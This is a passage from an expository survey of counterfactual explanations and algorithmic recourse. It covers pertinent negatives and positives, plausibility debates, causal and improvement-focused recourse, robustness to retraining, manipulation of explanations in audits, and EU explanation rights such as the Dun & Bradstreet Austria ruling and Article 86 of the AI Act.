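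In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) look for conditions on features that together guarantee the other output for every input that meets them, rather than for a single changed input. If the small lender accepts applications only from people with at most two missed payments, an income of 60 guarantees approval whether an applicant has missed none, one or two. Ignatiev and colleagues found that their explanations generally change no more features than those from popular methods that return single inputs. But giving this guarantee requires a solver to reason about the model's internal rules, which is much harder for a large neural network than for the lender's formula.

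### Pertinent positives and negatives

In 2018, Dhurandhar and colleagues designed a search for contrastive explanations. It looks for a pertinent negative, which is a minimal set of absent features that would change the output if they were present. It also looks for a pertinent positive, which is a minimal set of present features that is enough on its own to produce the same output. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative might be the strokes that would close its loops and turn it into an 8, and the pertinent positive might be the few strokes that are enough for the classifier to label it a 3.

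A pertinent negative is a counterfactual that only adds to the input. A pertinent positive leaves the output unchanged, so it isn't a counterfactual. It resembles the sufficiency that attributions mainly capture. The method uses both to explain why an input was classified as a 3, which requires two searches.

To change the output, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, reuse a penalty from Dhurandhar and colleagues. The penalty is the probability of the original class minus the highest probability of any other class, and the search reduces it until another class is more probable. That class isn't specified in advance, so the search determines the foil, and it may explain why the image is a 3 rather than an 8 to someone who wanted to know why it isn't a 5. In one of Van Looveren and Klaise's illustrations, a search turned a handwritten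 5 into a 3, but produced a 6 after they added another term to the objective.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The 3 in that illustration still looked like a 5. This is a common result for images, because searching for a nearby input with a different output also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. DeepFool, a method for producing them, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this is the same mathematical problem as theirs.

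A counterfactual differs from an adversarial example in whether the new output is correct for the changed input. If an applicant's income really rose to 60, their circumstances would be different, and approving them would be correct under the lender's rule. If someone alters a few hundred pixels of a handwritten 9 too faintly for anyone to notice, the image is still a 9, and a classifier that now labels it a 7 has made a mistake. Both changed inputs are valid because the model does give them the other output, so validity can't distinguish a counterfactual from an adversarial example.

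Wachter and colleagues suggest that a suitable distance measure would help avoid adversarial examples, because adversarial methods tend to make small changes to many features instead of larger changes to a few. They also suspect that adversarial images lie slightly outside the range of real images. They argue that realism matters at least as much as closeness, because a counterfactual is supposed to describe a possible world. In 2017, they did not yet consider counterfactuals reliable enough to explain image classifiers.

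In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which was right more than 90% of the time, and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original. A method that looks for inputs the model classifies with high confidence returned something that looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which uses a separate model of what digits look like, returned a much more convincing 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

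One practical test is to retrain the classifier and check whether the changed image still gets the new class. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) scores search methods by the share of their successful counterfactuals that also change the retrained classifier's output. A low share suggests that the changes exploit quirks of one set of weights. Some adversarial examples will still pass the test, because they often fool several models at once. The test also counts against counterfactuals that rely on a quirk of the original model, even though someone investigating that model may need to find that quirk.

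### Prototypes and paths through the data

Many search methods try to keep counterfactuals realistic by comparing them with real data. Dhurandhar and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on real digits reconstructs unusual images badly, so the search can treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that an image is unrealistic. But a slightly altered 5 is still a realistic 5, and the autoencoder reconstructs it well even when the classifier labels it a 3.

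Van Looveren and Klaise therefore compare the counterfactual with examples of the new class. They use the classifier to label a sample of data, then make a prototype for each class by averaging the few codes nearest to the original's. The search moves towards the nearest prototype of another class. Without an autoencoder, the search can use a nearby example of the other class as the prototype.

Adding the prototype also speeds up the search. For digit images, it cut the average time from 13.1 seconds to 3.1 and the number of steps from about 5,200 to 835. The saving can be greater when the software can query the model but has no access to its internals. It then has to estimate gradients by nudging each of the 784 pixels up and down, which takes 1,568 queries per step. With a prototype to guide the search, Van Looveren and Klaise could drop the penalty for missing the wanted output and query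 the model only once per step, to check whether the class had changed. However, the changes were less sparse than those from the plain search, which changed the images least.

A realistic counterfactual may still be hard to reach from the original case. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) looks for a route through regions with many real cases. It connects training examples that are close to each other and gives each connection a weighted length, which is the distance between the two examples multiplied by a weight that is larger where data are scarce. In the paper's experiments, the weight is the negative logarithm of the density. A route of length 15 through a region with a density of 0.01 then has a weighted length of 69, while a route of length 20 through a region with a density of 0.3 has a weighted length of only 24. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the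 smallest weighted length to any example that the model gives the wanted classification with enough confidence.

Because FACE ends at a real example, its counterfactuals are as realistic as the data. The user can also delete connections that make no sense, such as those that would make a person younger. But FACE can return only cases that are already in the data, and if the settings are too strict it returns nothing. It also scales badly. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a common implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of examples, so the study ran FACE on only a fraction of its data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) replaces the steps between examples with a continuous path and adds up how improbable each stretch is under a statistical model of the data.

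### Generative models for tables, images and text

A search can stay among realistic inputs by using a generative model, which produces new examples that resemble its training data. REVISE changes an autoencoder's encoding of the input instead of the input itself, then decodes the result. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) introduced a similar method for tables, called C-CHVAE, which doesn't need a measure of distance between inputs. The lender therefore doesn't have to choose a scale for income, but the distance between two applicants then depends on how the autoencoder happens to arrange their encodings.

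Many recent methods for images use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to use them for counterfactuals. As the noise is removed, the classifier's gradients steer the picture towards the wanted class. Ordinary classifiers work on clean images, but most of the steering happens while the picture is still noisy. Some methods therefore estimate the clean image at each step, though errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) avoid the separate classifier by building one into the diffusion model, and the counterfactuals explain this built-in classifier. It uses concepts that people can understand, and a user can switch each one on or off to see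 how the picture changes.

Several methods from 2026 use flow matching, which trains a network to carry examples from one group to another along fairly direct routes. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image pixels and needs much less computation than diffusion methods. *FlowCF* (2026) applies it to tables. Its network learns to move cases from the unwanted outcome to the wanted one, and a gate limits each move to a few features. On six datasets it made sparser and smaller numerical changes than six competing methods. It produces a counterfactual in a single pass without querying the model being explained, so someone still has to run the model to check that the result is valid. Results are hard to compare between papers because researchers use different models, measures and divisions of the data. To make comparison easier, *CEL* (2026) runs 14 methods on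 18 datasets under the same conditions.

Retraining the model can also make a counterfactual invalid. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) trains a generator against a range of plausible models instead of one, so that its counterfactuals are more likely to stay valid when the model changes.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, also from 2026, builds a database of the image regions that account for positive classifications, rather than training a generator. It then uses these regions to construct counterfactuals for new images.

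Gradient search is hard to apply to text because a small step away from one word doesn't usually lead to another word. Language models can propose whole rewrites instead. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a language model labels a text, edits it as little as possible to get the opposite label, and then labels the edited version. In one variant, it first identifies the reasons for the original label and then edits those parts. The final labelling is essential because a fluent rewrite may not get the opposite label. A fluent rewrite may also be unrealistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models on clinical cases, warns that rewriting methods such as Polyjuice need stricter standards of plausibility before anyone uses them in medicine.

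### Should a counterfactual be plausible?

Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that an implausible counterfactual can be useless or even offensive, as when an insurer tells a severely disabled applicant to do more sport. They add that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are scarce, so a person who followed a counterfactual into such a region would be relying on a doubtful prediction. For example, a lender could approve the changed application and the borrower could still default.

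Altmeyer and colleagues object that methods such as REVISE get their realism from a second model. The convincing 7 may show what that second model has learned about sevens and very little about the classifier. In his doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Altmeyer calls the pursuit of plausibility at all costs misguided. He points out that one can generally produce plausible counterfactuals even for very fragile models, which may lead people to trust those models.

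Requiring a counterfactual to be plausible can hide how a model behaves. Van Looveren and Klaise argue for plausibility with the example of a model that values a house at under £500,000, but above that if bedrooms are added without any extra floor space. They consider this a poor counterfactual because houses in the higher price range are usually bigger. A search that also increased the floor space would return a more typical house, but the owner would no longer learn that extra bedrooms alone are enough, which someone checking the model for faults would want to know.

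Altmeyer and colleagues propose that a counterfactual should resemble what the model has learned about the wanted class. They call this faithfulness, using the word more narrowly than Jacovi and Goldberg do. Their method, ECCCo, adds two terms to the usual penalty and distance. One favours inputs to which the classifier gives a high raw score for the wanted class, and the other favours inputs that the classifier can assign to a class with little uncertainty. When the wanted class is 7, the counterfactual should look like a 7 if the classifier has learned what a 7 looks like and strange if it hasn't, so a strange counterfactual suggests a problem with the classifier.

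This depends on the raw scores carrying that information, and a classifier's training may not ensure that they do. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between the classes' raw scores. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from one input to the next. ECCCo can therefore find different counterfactuals for two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every possible input. ECCCo also needs access to the model's gradients, which a refused applicant or an outside auditor is unlikely to have.

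Much of this dispute arises because people use counterfactuals for different purposes. An applicant who plans to reapply needs a counterfactual that could occur in the real world and loses little if the search skips stranger inputs that the model would also have approved, but a developer looking for faults needs to see those inputs. Neither can avoid trade-offs because, as Altmeyer notes, moving a counterfactual closer to typical members of the new class generally moves it further from the original input.

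*Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes reducing the conflict by changing the model. Its method runs a search like Wachter and colleagues' during training and uses the results to teach the model to associate each class with realistic inputs. A counterfactual that reflects such a model should then also be plausible. Because the method changes how a model is trained, it doesn't help explain one that is already in use.

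## Can a person act on a counterfactual explanation?

A refused applicant who plans to reapply needs to know what to do, but a counterfactual explanation only describes an input that the model would have approved. Recourse means the actions a person can take to get a better decision in future. The small lender's applicant, with an income of 45 thousand and two missed payments, had three valid counterfactuals for the ordinary loan: an income of 60 thousand, an income of 50 thousand with one missed payment, or no missed payments. The applicant can't undo payments missed last year, so the only counterfactual they can act on is the first, which requires raising their income to 60 thousand.

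### Features that people can change

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes that a person could make. Some features are immutable, and others can change in only one direction. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but can't lose one. The remaining features are actionable within limits, such as the requirement that the number of credit cards be a whole number.

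Their software uses integer programming to find the easiest permitted change that alters a linear model's decision. If no such change exists, the solver proves it, whereas a gradient search can fail to find a change that does exist. The small lender's applicant has no recourse for the higher-rate loan, because that loan excludes anyone with more than one missed payment. For the ordinary loan, everyone has recourse in principle, because a high enough income makes up for any number of missed payments. But someone with ten missed payments would need an income of 140, so it also matters how difficult the change is.

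Ustun and colleagues measure difficulty in percentiles. When they audit a model, they score an action's difficulty, which they call its cost, as the largest percentile shift it requires in any one feature. A score of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles to get approved, such as from the median income to the 75th percentile. When they advise individuals, they use a formula that rates each step as harder for people who are already near the top. Moving from the 90th percentile to the 95th is rated as hard as moving from the 50th to the 75th, because each halves the share of people still ahead. Unless an expert adjusts them, both measures give the same percentile shift the same score in every feature.

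One of their experiments used records of 30,000 credit card holders. The researchers trained a series of models with an increasingly strong penalty on the weights, which makes training drop more features. Accuracy changed little, but recourse changed a lot. Everyone had recourse when the penalty was weak. As it grew, fewer people did, and the median cost for those who still had recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39. The researchers traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, and they suggest recording only recent defaults instead. The small lender could likewise count only payments missed in the past three years, so that the applicant could reapply once the old ones no longer counted.

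Another experiment compared a model trained on a full sample of borrowers with one trained on the same sample without anyone under 35, to imitate a lender whose records include few young people. Each model approved 10% of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. On the German Credit data, the cost of recourse also differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, although the model did not use gender.

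These figures depend on which features the researchers counted as actionable. In the experiment on young borrowers, they counted every feature except age and number of dependents. Their suggested changes for a 28-year-old include reducing the number of payments that were 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, which is the kind of change the small lender's applicant can't make. The true cost of recourse may therefore have been higher under both models.

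### Changes that cause other changes

Ustun and colleagues' method treats each feature as if a person could change it without affecting the others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how this can lead to bad advice. In their example, a lender approves a loan when salary plus five times bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. Raising either the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000 would be enough if the other stayed the same. An ordinary search returns the higher balance because it is the smaller change.

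But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the score directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings. The applicant therefore needs a raise of only 25,000 / 2.5 = 10,000.

| Change | Salary | Balance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Salary alone | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Balance alone | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
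| Salary, with savings following | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

To calculate the last row, Karimi and colleagues use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. Here the balance equals 0.3 × salary plus an amount for everything else that affects this person's savings. From the current figures, this amount is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. They keep it fixed, set the salary to 85,000 and get a new balance of 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

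The effort of an action includes only what the person does deliberately, so the extra 3,000 in savings adds nothing to it. With each change divided by the range of its feature, raising the salary to 85,000 takes about half as much effort as raising the balance to 30,000. However, the equation ignores the time the savings take to grow. On the day of the raise, the balance is still 25,000 and the score is 210,000, so an applicant who reapplied immediately would be refused again.

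Side effects can also stop an action from working. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy to higher ground because a counterfactual explanation suggests that this would improve the yield. If the temperature drops by a degree with every 100 metres of height, the move might not help. In general, people who make the changes in a counterfactual end up with the input it describes only if those changes don't affect other features, or if they can keep the other features constant.

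Taking causes into account also separates features a person can change directly from those they can change only indirectly. A credit score can rise when someone earns or saves more, but telling them to raise it doesn't tell them how.

On the German Credit data, Karimi and colleagues considered a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The advice from the ordinary search was to wait six years. The advice from their method was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months, and by their measure this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people whom the model classed as risky, following the ordinary advice took an average of 39% more effort than following theirs when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. But they estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the same data, and then used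 those equations to work out what would happen to each person, so the advice may fail if the equations are wrong.

Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known, but argue that searching without one also assumes something about causes, either that features don't influence each other or that people can hold them constant without effort. This assumption is clearly false for salary and savings. An approximate causal model may therefore be better than none, but a lender that uses one can't promise that its advice will work.

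### Approval without improvement

Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as one way to raise a bank balance. Borrowing 5,000 would get their applicant the loan, but it would leave the applicant 5,000 further in debt and no better able to repay. Ustun and colleagues warn that such advice can harm the person who follows it, since someone who gets a loan and then defaults may be worse off than before.

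The problem arises because a model can predict an outcome from its effects as well as its causes. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that admits visitors without a recent Covid test if a model predicts that they are not infected. Cough drops can change the prediction by relieving a visitor's symptoms, but the visitor is still infected. Vaccination reduces the risk of infection itself. The paper calls a better prediction "acceptance" and a better outcome "improvement". Both ordinary counterfactuals and the method of Karimi and colleagues aim only at acceptance, so they may recommend cough drops, which take less effort than vaccination.

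König and colleagues' method instead looks for the easiest action that makes the good outcome itself likely enough. Only changing a cause of the outcome can do this, so the method never recommends treating a symptom. It needs a causal model that includes the outcome as well as the features. If the model's full equations are known, the method estimates the action's effect on the individual. If only the causal diagram is known, it estimates the effect on people who share the characteristics that the action leaves unchanged, such as postcode when the action is vaccination.

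Improvement is of little use to an applicant if the model doesn't recognize it. König and colleagues prove that, if γ is the probability of a good outcome after the action and t is the model's approval threshold, then

probability of approval ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

If the model's average score after the action equals γ, then with γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of people who follow the advice will be approved. For the version that uses only the diagram, an accurate ordinary model meets this condition as long as no hidden factor affects several of the variables and the model was trained on cases like the new ones.

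The researchers tested the method on simulated people, for whom they knew the true causes. In one simulation, an employer predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website. With ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse, every rejected applicant got advice to improve their GitHub profile, for example by adding more commits (recorded code changes). Almost none of the applicants who did so became qualified. With the improvement-focused method, they got advice to earn a degree or gain experience, which worked but took much more effort.

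An employer could instead change the model so that it relies less on features that are easy to manipulate. But these features are often informative, just as symptoms help predict infection, so the model would become less accurate. Improvement can also be hard to define. König and colleagues point out that the outcome a hiring model should predict is vague, and accept that gaming a model may be justified when its task is morally questionable.

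### Advice that expires

Lenders regularly retrain their models, and an applicant may need months or years to act on advice. A minimal counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies at the decision boundary. The small lender's applicant needs an income of exactly 60. If retraining reduced the weight on income from 0.1 to 0.095, an applicant who had reached 60 would score 5.7 − 2 − 4 = −0.3, and the lender would refuse them again.

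In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) measured how often this happens by generating advice from one model and testing it on another trained on different data of the same kind. The second model used a corrected version of the records for German Credit, data from a different period for small business loans in California, and data from a different school for pupils in Portugal.

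They also proposed robust algorithmic recourse (ROAR), which repeatedly finds the small change to the model that would most damage the current advice, then adjusts the advice to withstand it. Suppose the small lender expects the weight on income to stay between 0.09 and 0.11 and the rest of the formula to stay the same. The worst case is 0.09, so the robust advice is to earn 6 / 0.09 = 66.7 thousand, which is 6.7 thousand more than the original advice.

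For logistic regression, the table shows the percentage of advice that still worked with the second model. The average cost of following the advice is in brackets.

| Difference in the data | Wachter and colleagues' search | Ustun and colleagues' method | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected records | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Different period | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
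| Different school | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

Nearly all the advice worked with the original model, so checking its validity on the day of the refusal would have revealed almost no problems. ROAR's advice was much more likely to still work after retraining, but it usually took more effort to follow, about three times as much as the alternatives on the corrected records. For neural networks, ROAR relies on a linear approximation of the model. On German Credit, 22% of its advice for a neural network failed even before retraining.

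ROAR protects only against the changes to the model that its user anticipates. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) develops more algorithms for the same worst-case problem and describes an alternative, Robust Bayesian Recourse, that accounts for changes in the data instead. Advice that leads to real improvement may also stay valid longer, since any accurate model should detect the improvement. König and colleagues trained several equally accurate models on the same data and found that advice generated for one model often failed with the others when it came from ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, while improvement-focused advice was almost unaffected.

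A lender could also promise to honour its advice until a stated date, even if its model changes. This would move the risk of a change from the applicant to the lender. But if following the advice improves the prediction and not the applicant's chance of repaying, the promise commits the lender to approving people it has reason to think will default.

### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can also stop working because many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, return to the employer who values GitHub activity. Free tools can add commits to a profile every day. If many rejected applicants use them, activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may ignore it and reject the applicants who followed the advice again.

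The paper gives an example in which even advice about causes, such as getting a degree, isn't safe. Half of the applicants have a degree. Applicants' levels of autonomy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the employer can't observe them. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree only the qualified are.

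The employer accepts any group in which at least half are qualified. This includes people with a degree, of whom 55% are qualified, and active people without one, all of whom are qualified. It rejects inactive people without a degree and advises them to get one. Their autonomy is at most 0.55, and even with a degree only those above 0.45 will be qualified, which is 18% of the group (0.10 / 0.55). If a fifth of the data for the next model comes from people who followed the advice, only about 43% of the people with a degree are qualified. The new model therefore rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

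The advice fails because GitHub activity determined who received it. The people told to get a degree were a group with low autonomy, and once they had the degree, the employer could no longer tell them apart from other graduates. König and colleagues prove that advice about causes is safe if the unobserved influences take new values before the next decision, as the weather might. It is also safe if those influences stay the same and the features carry the same information about them before and after the action. Many simple causal models meet the second condition, including those in which the unobserved influences are added to a linear formula.

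König and colleagues then simulated retraining with a third of the data coming from people who had followed advice. In a simulation based on real college admissions data, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse. It did not fall in any of the simulations for people who followed improvement-focused advice. However, the researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the ordinary methods always recommended changing effects. The experiments show how badly such advice can fail but not how often real lenders or employers would give it.

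### Cheaper advice for a favoured group

An auditor can check for discrimination by comparing how much people in different groups would have to change to get a favourable decision, as Ustun and colleagues did with men and women. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed how a dishonest lender could pass such a check. They trained models for which counterfactual searches returned changes of similar size for two groups. When they slightly altered the records of people in the favoured group before running the search, it returned much smaller changes for that group. In one illustration, the alteration was half a year in a man's age.

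The trick works because a gradient search doesn't always find the nearest counterfactual. Slack and colleagues first look for a small alteration that would lead the model to approve refused members of the favoured group. They then continue training the model so that a search from someone's real record stops far away, while a search from the altered record stops nearby. The lender can show the auditor results from the real records and give favoured applicants the advice that requires smaller changes.

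The manipulation worked against Wachter and colleagues' search, a sparser version of it, DiCE and the prototype method, on data about loans and violent crime. The changes the favoured group needed to make for recourse became 2 to 20 times smaller, with no loss of accuracy. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) also reports reductions of 2.3 to 20.1 times.

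An auditor who checked only validity would miss the manipulation, because the counterfactuals that demand large changes can be valid without being minimal. Since the alteration is tiny, the counterfactual that demands smaller changes is also close to the real record, so a solver that proves it has found the nearest counterfactual should not be fooled in this way. For gradient searches, Slack and colleagues found that three defences helped: starting the search from a slightly random point, limiting the features it can change, and using a simpler model. An outside auditor can try the first two but not the third, because the lender chooses the model.

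### Why should anyone be given recourse?

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes two philosophical defences of recourse. One, by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, is based on people's ability to plan their lives. Someone who wants a house in five years needs institutions that are regular and understandable enough to plan around when working towards a loan, and a way to correct a bad result. On this view, the value of recourse depends on whether the advice lasts. The applicants in Upadhyay and colleagues' tests whose advice failed after retraining would have planned around a rule that no longer applied.

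Sullivan and Verreault-Julien start from the capability approach, which judges people's circumstances by the real options they have to live in ways they value. For them, recourse has to offer changes that a person can make, and enough variety to suit people with different preferences about time and cost. The small lender's applicant has only one option, to earn a third more. If the applicant can't do that, the advice offers no real opportunity, even though it is true.

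Neither account implies that every model should let people change its decisions. Ustun and colleagues argue for recourse in lending, hiring and social services, but don't assume a universal right to it in criminal justice. There they argue only that a defendant predicted to reoffend should be able to change the prediction by clearing their criminal record, because otherwise age alone could be enough for the model to predict that some people will reoffend.

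A lender that tells thousands of people how to get approved also influences how they work, study and save. Huang and Grote report the concern that this may be paternalistic, even when the changes seem to be in people's interests. König and colleagues add that an institution could steer applicants towards whatever makes its model more accurate or serves its own goals. Requiring advice to lead to improvement doesn't remove this risk, because the institution still decides what counts as a good outcome.

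Recourse also requires the person who was refused to make the changes. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse assumes the original decision was correct. If the small lender had recorded someone else's missed payments under the applicant's name, telling the applicant to earn another 15 thousand would make them make up for the lender's mistake.

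## Does a counterfactual help someone challenge a decision?

Contestability is a person's ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it reversed. Advice on how to qualify next time doesn't help with that. European Union (EU) law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, and the EU's highest court has suggested that a counterfactual could be a suitable explanation for this purpose. Critics reply that a single counterfactual is rarely enough to get a decision reversed.

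### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, after an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The company told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and argued that a trade secret protected the rest. The information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which didn't fit the refusal.

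A Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula and the value the company had assigned to her for each factor. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice decided that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them express their view of the decision and contest it. Sending someone a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible.

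The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court didn't say how many changes a company must report or who chooses them. The remark is also about clarity, and a clear explanation may still give someone no grounds for a challenge. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow a challenge that is "real, profound and promising". The Court answered that people must be able to exercise their rights effectively, but didn't say how good their chances must be.

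Companies can't use trade secrets to refuse every request. They must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

### Explanation rights in December 2026

The GDPR's right to contest covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Two newer laws give people a right to an explanation even when a human took part in the decision.

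One is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, which covers refusals like the small lender's. Under Article 18, when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of borrowers' data, they can ask for human intervention, get a clear explanation and have a person review the decision. EU countries had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. French borrowers have had these rights since that day, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026). *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, a guide from the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, gives the same starting date for Germany's new credit law.

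The other is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including most credit scoring. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, unless another EU law already gives them that right.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. A recent amendment left the AI Act's general starting date at 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But for credit scoring and similar uses, it postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the delay doesn't cover it directly. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a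 lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

None of these laws prescribes a particular kind of explanation, whereas US law requires lenders to state their main reasons for a refusal. *Explainable AI for the EU Right to Explanation* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, 2026) systematically reviews research meant to connect law and explainable AI. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), apparently referring to this review, reports that most of that research fails to connect them. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that explanation rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are too different.

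*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) identifies the properties the law requires, such as faithfulness and robustness, and ranks explanation methods by how well they provide them. But an explanation can have such properties and still be useless for challenging a decision. "With an income of 60, you would have been approved" is true and easy to understand, but it gives the small lender's applicant no reason to think the refusal was wrong.

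### An error somewhere nearby

Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would help people contest decisions by showing them which facts had mattered, but did not say when a challenge should succeed. Freiesleben and colleagues try to answer that question in a paper that won the best paper award at AIES 2026, an AI ethics conference.

They distinguish two ways a decision can be correct. A normatively correct decision matches what the lender cares about, whether the applicant would repay. An epistemically correct decision applies the lender's threshold to the true probability of repayment among people with the applicant's features. Suppose the small lender wants to approve only people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and that 70% of people with an income of 45 and two missed payments would repay. Refusing them all is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect for the 70% who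 would repay, though nobody can tell in advance who they are.

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank the possible grounds for a challenge, with the strongest first.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Facts the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true features justify approval | Errors in the data, or disagreement among equally good models |
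| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for this applicant or a similar one | A counterfactual that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for this applicant or a similar one | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

The intuition behind counterfactuals is continuity, the idea that people with very similar features should get the same decision. If the lender refuses one applicant but would approve another who is almost identical, and continuity applies to them, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval.

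In the paper's counterexample, applicants have a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying. The lender should approve applicants at 0.5 or above, but a faulty model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2 and would approve one at 0.26. The refused applicant has found a real error, but correcting it would only mean refusing the applicant at 0.26 too.

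Continuity can't apply to every pair of similar applicants. If the small lender had to treat an income of 59.9 like an income of 60, then 59.8 like 59.9, and so on, it would approve everyone. Even a correct rule treats some nearly identical applicants differently, so a close counterfactual may show only that the applicant was near the boundary. This makes the case against counterfactuals stronger than the theorem suggests, since the theorem assumes the intuition is correct.

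A stranger counterfactual comes from a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on the German Credit data. The tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to reduce the chance of approval, so the result violates that intuition as well as continuity. The researchers chose this example because its counterfactual was the closest for any refused applicant. The tree was also a poor model, classifying about 68% of the test cases correctly when approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. An applicant who discovered this would have good reason to distrust the tree, but its mistake might be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

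LIME provides weaker evidence because it describes the model's scores, and a score can be wrong without changing any decision.

### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

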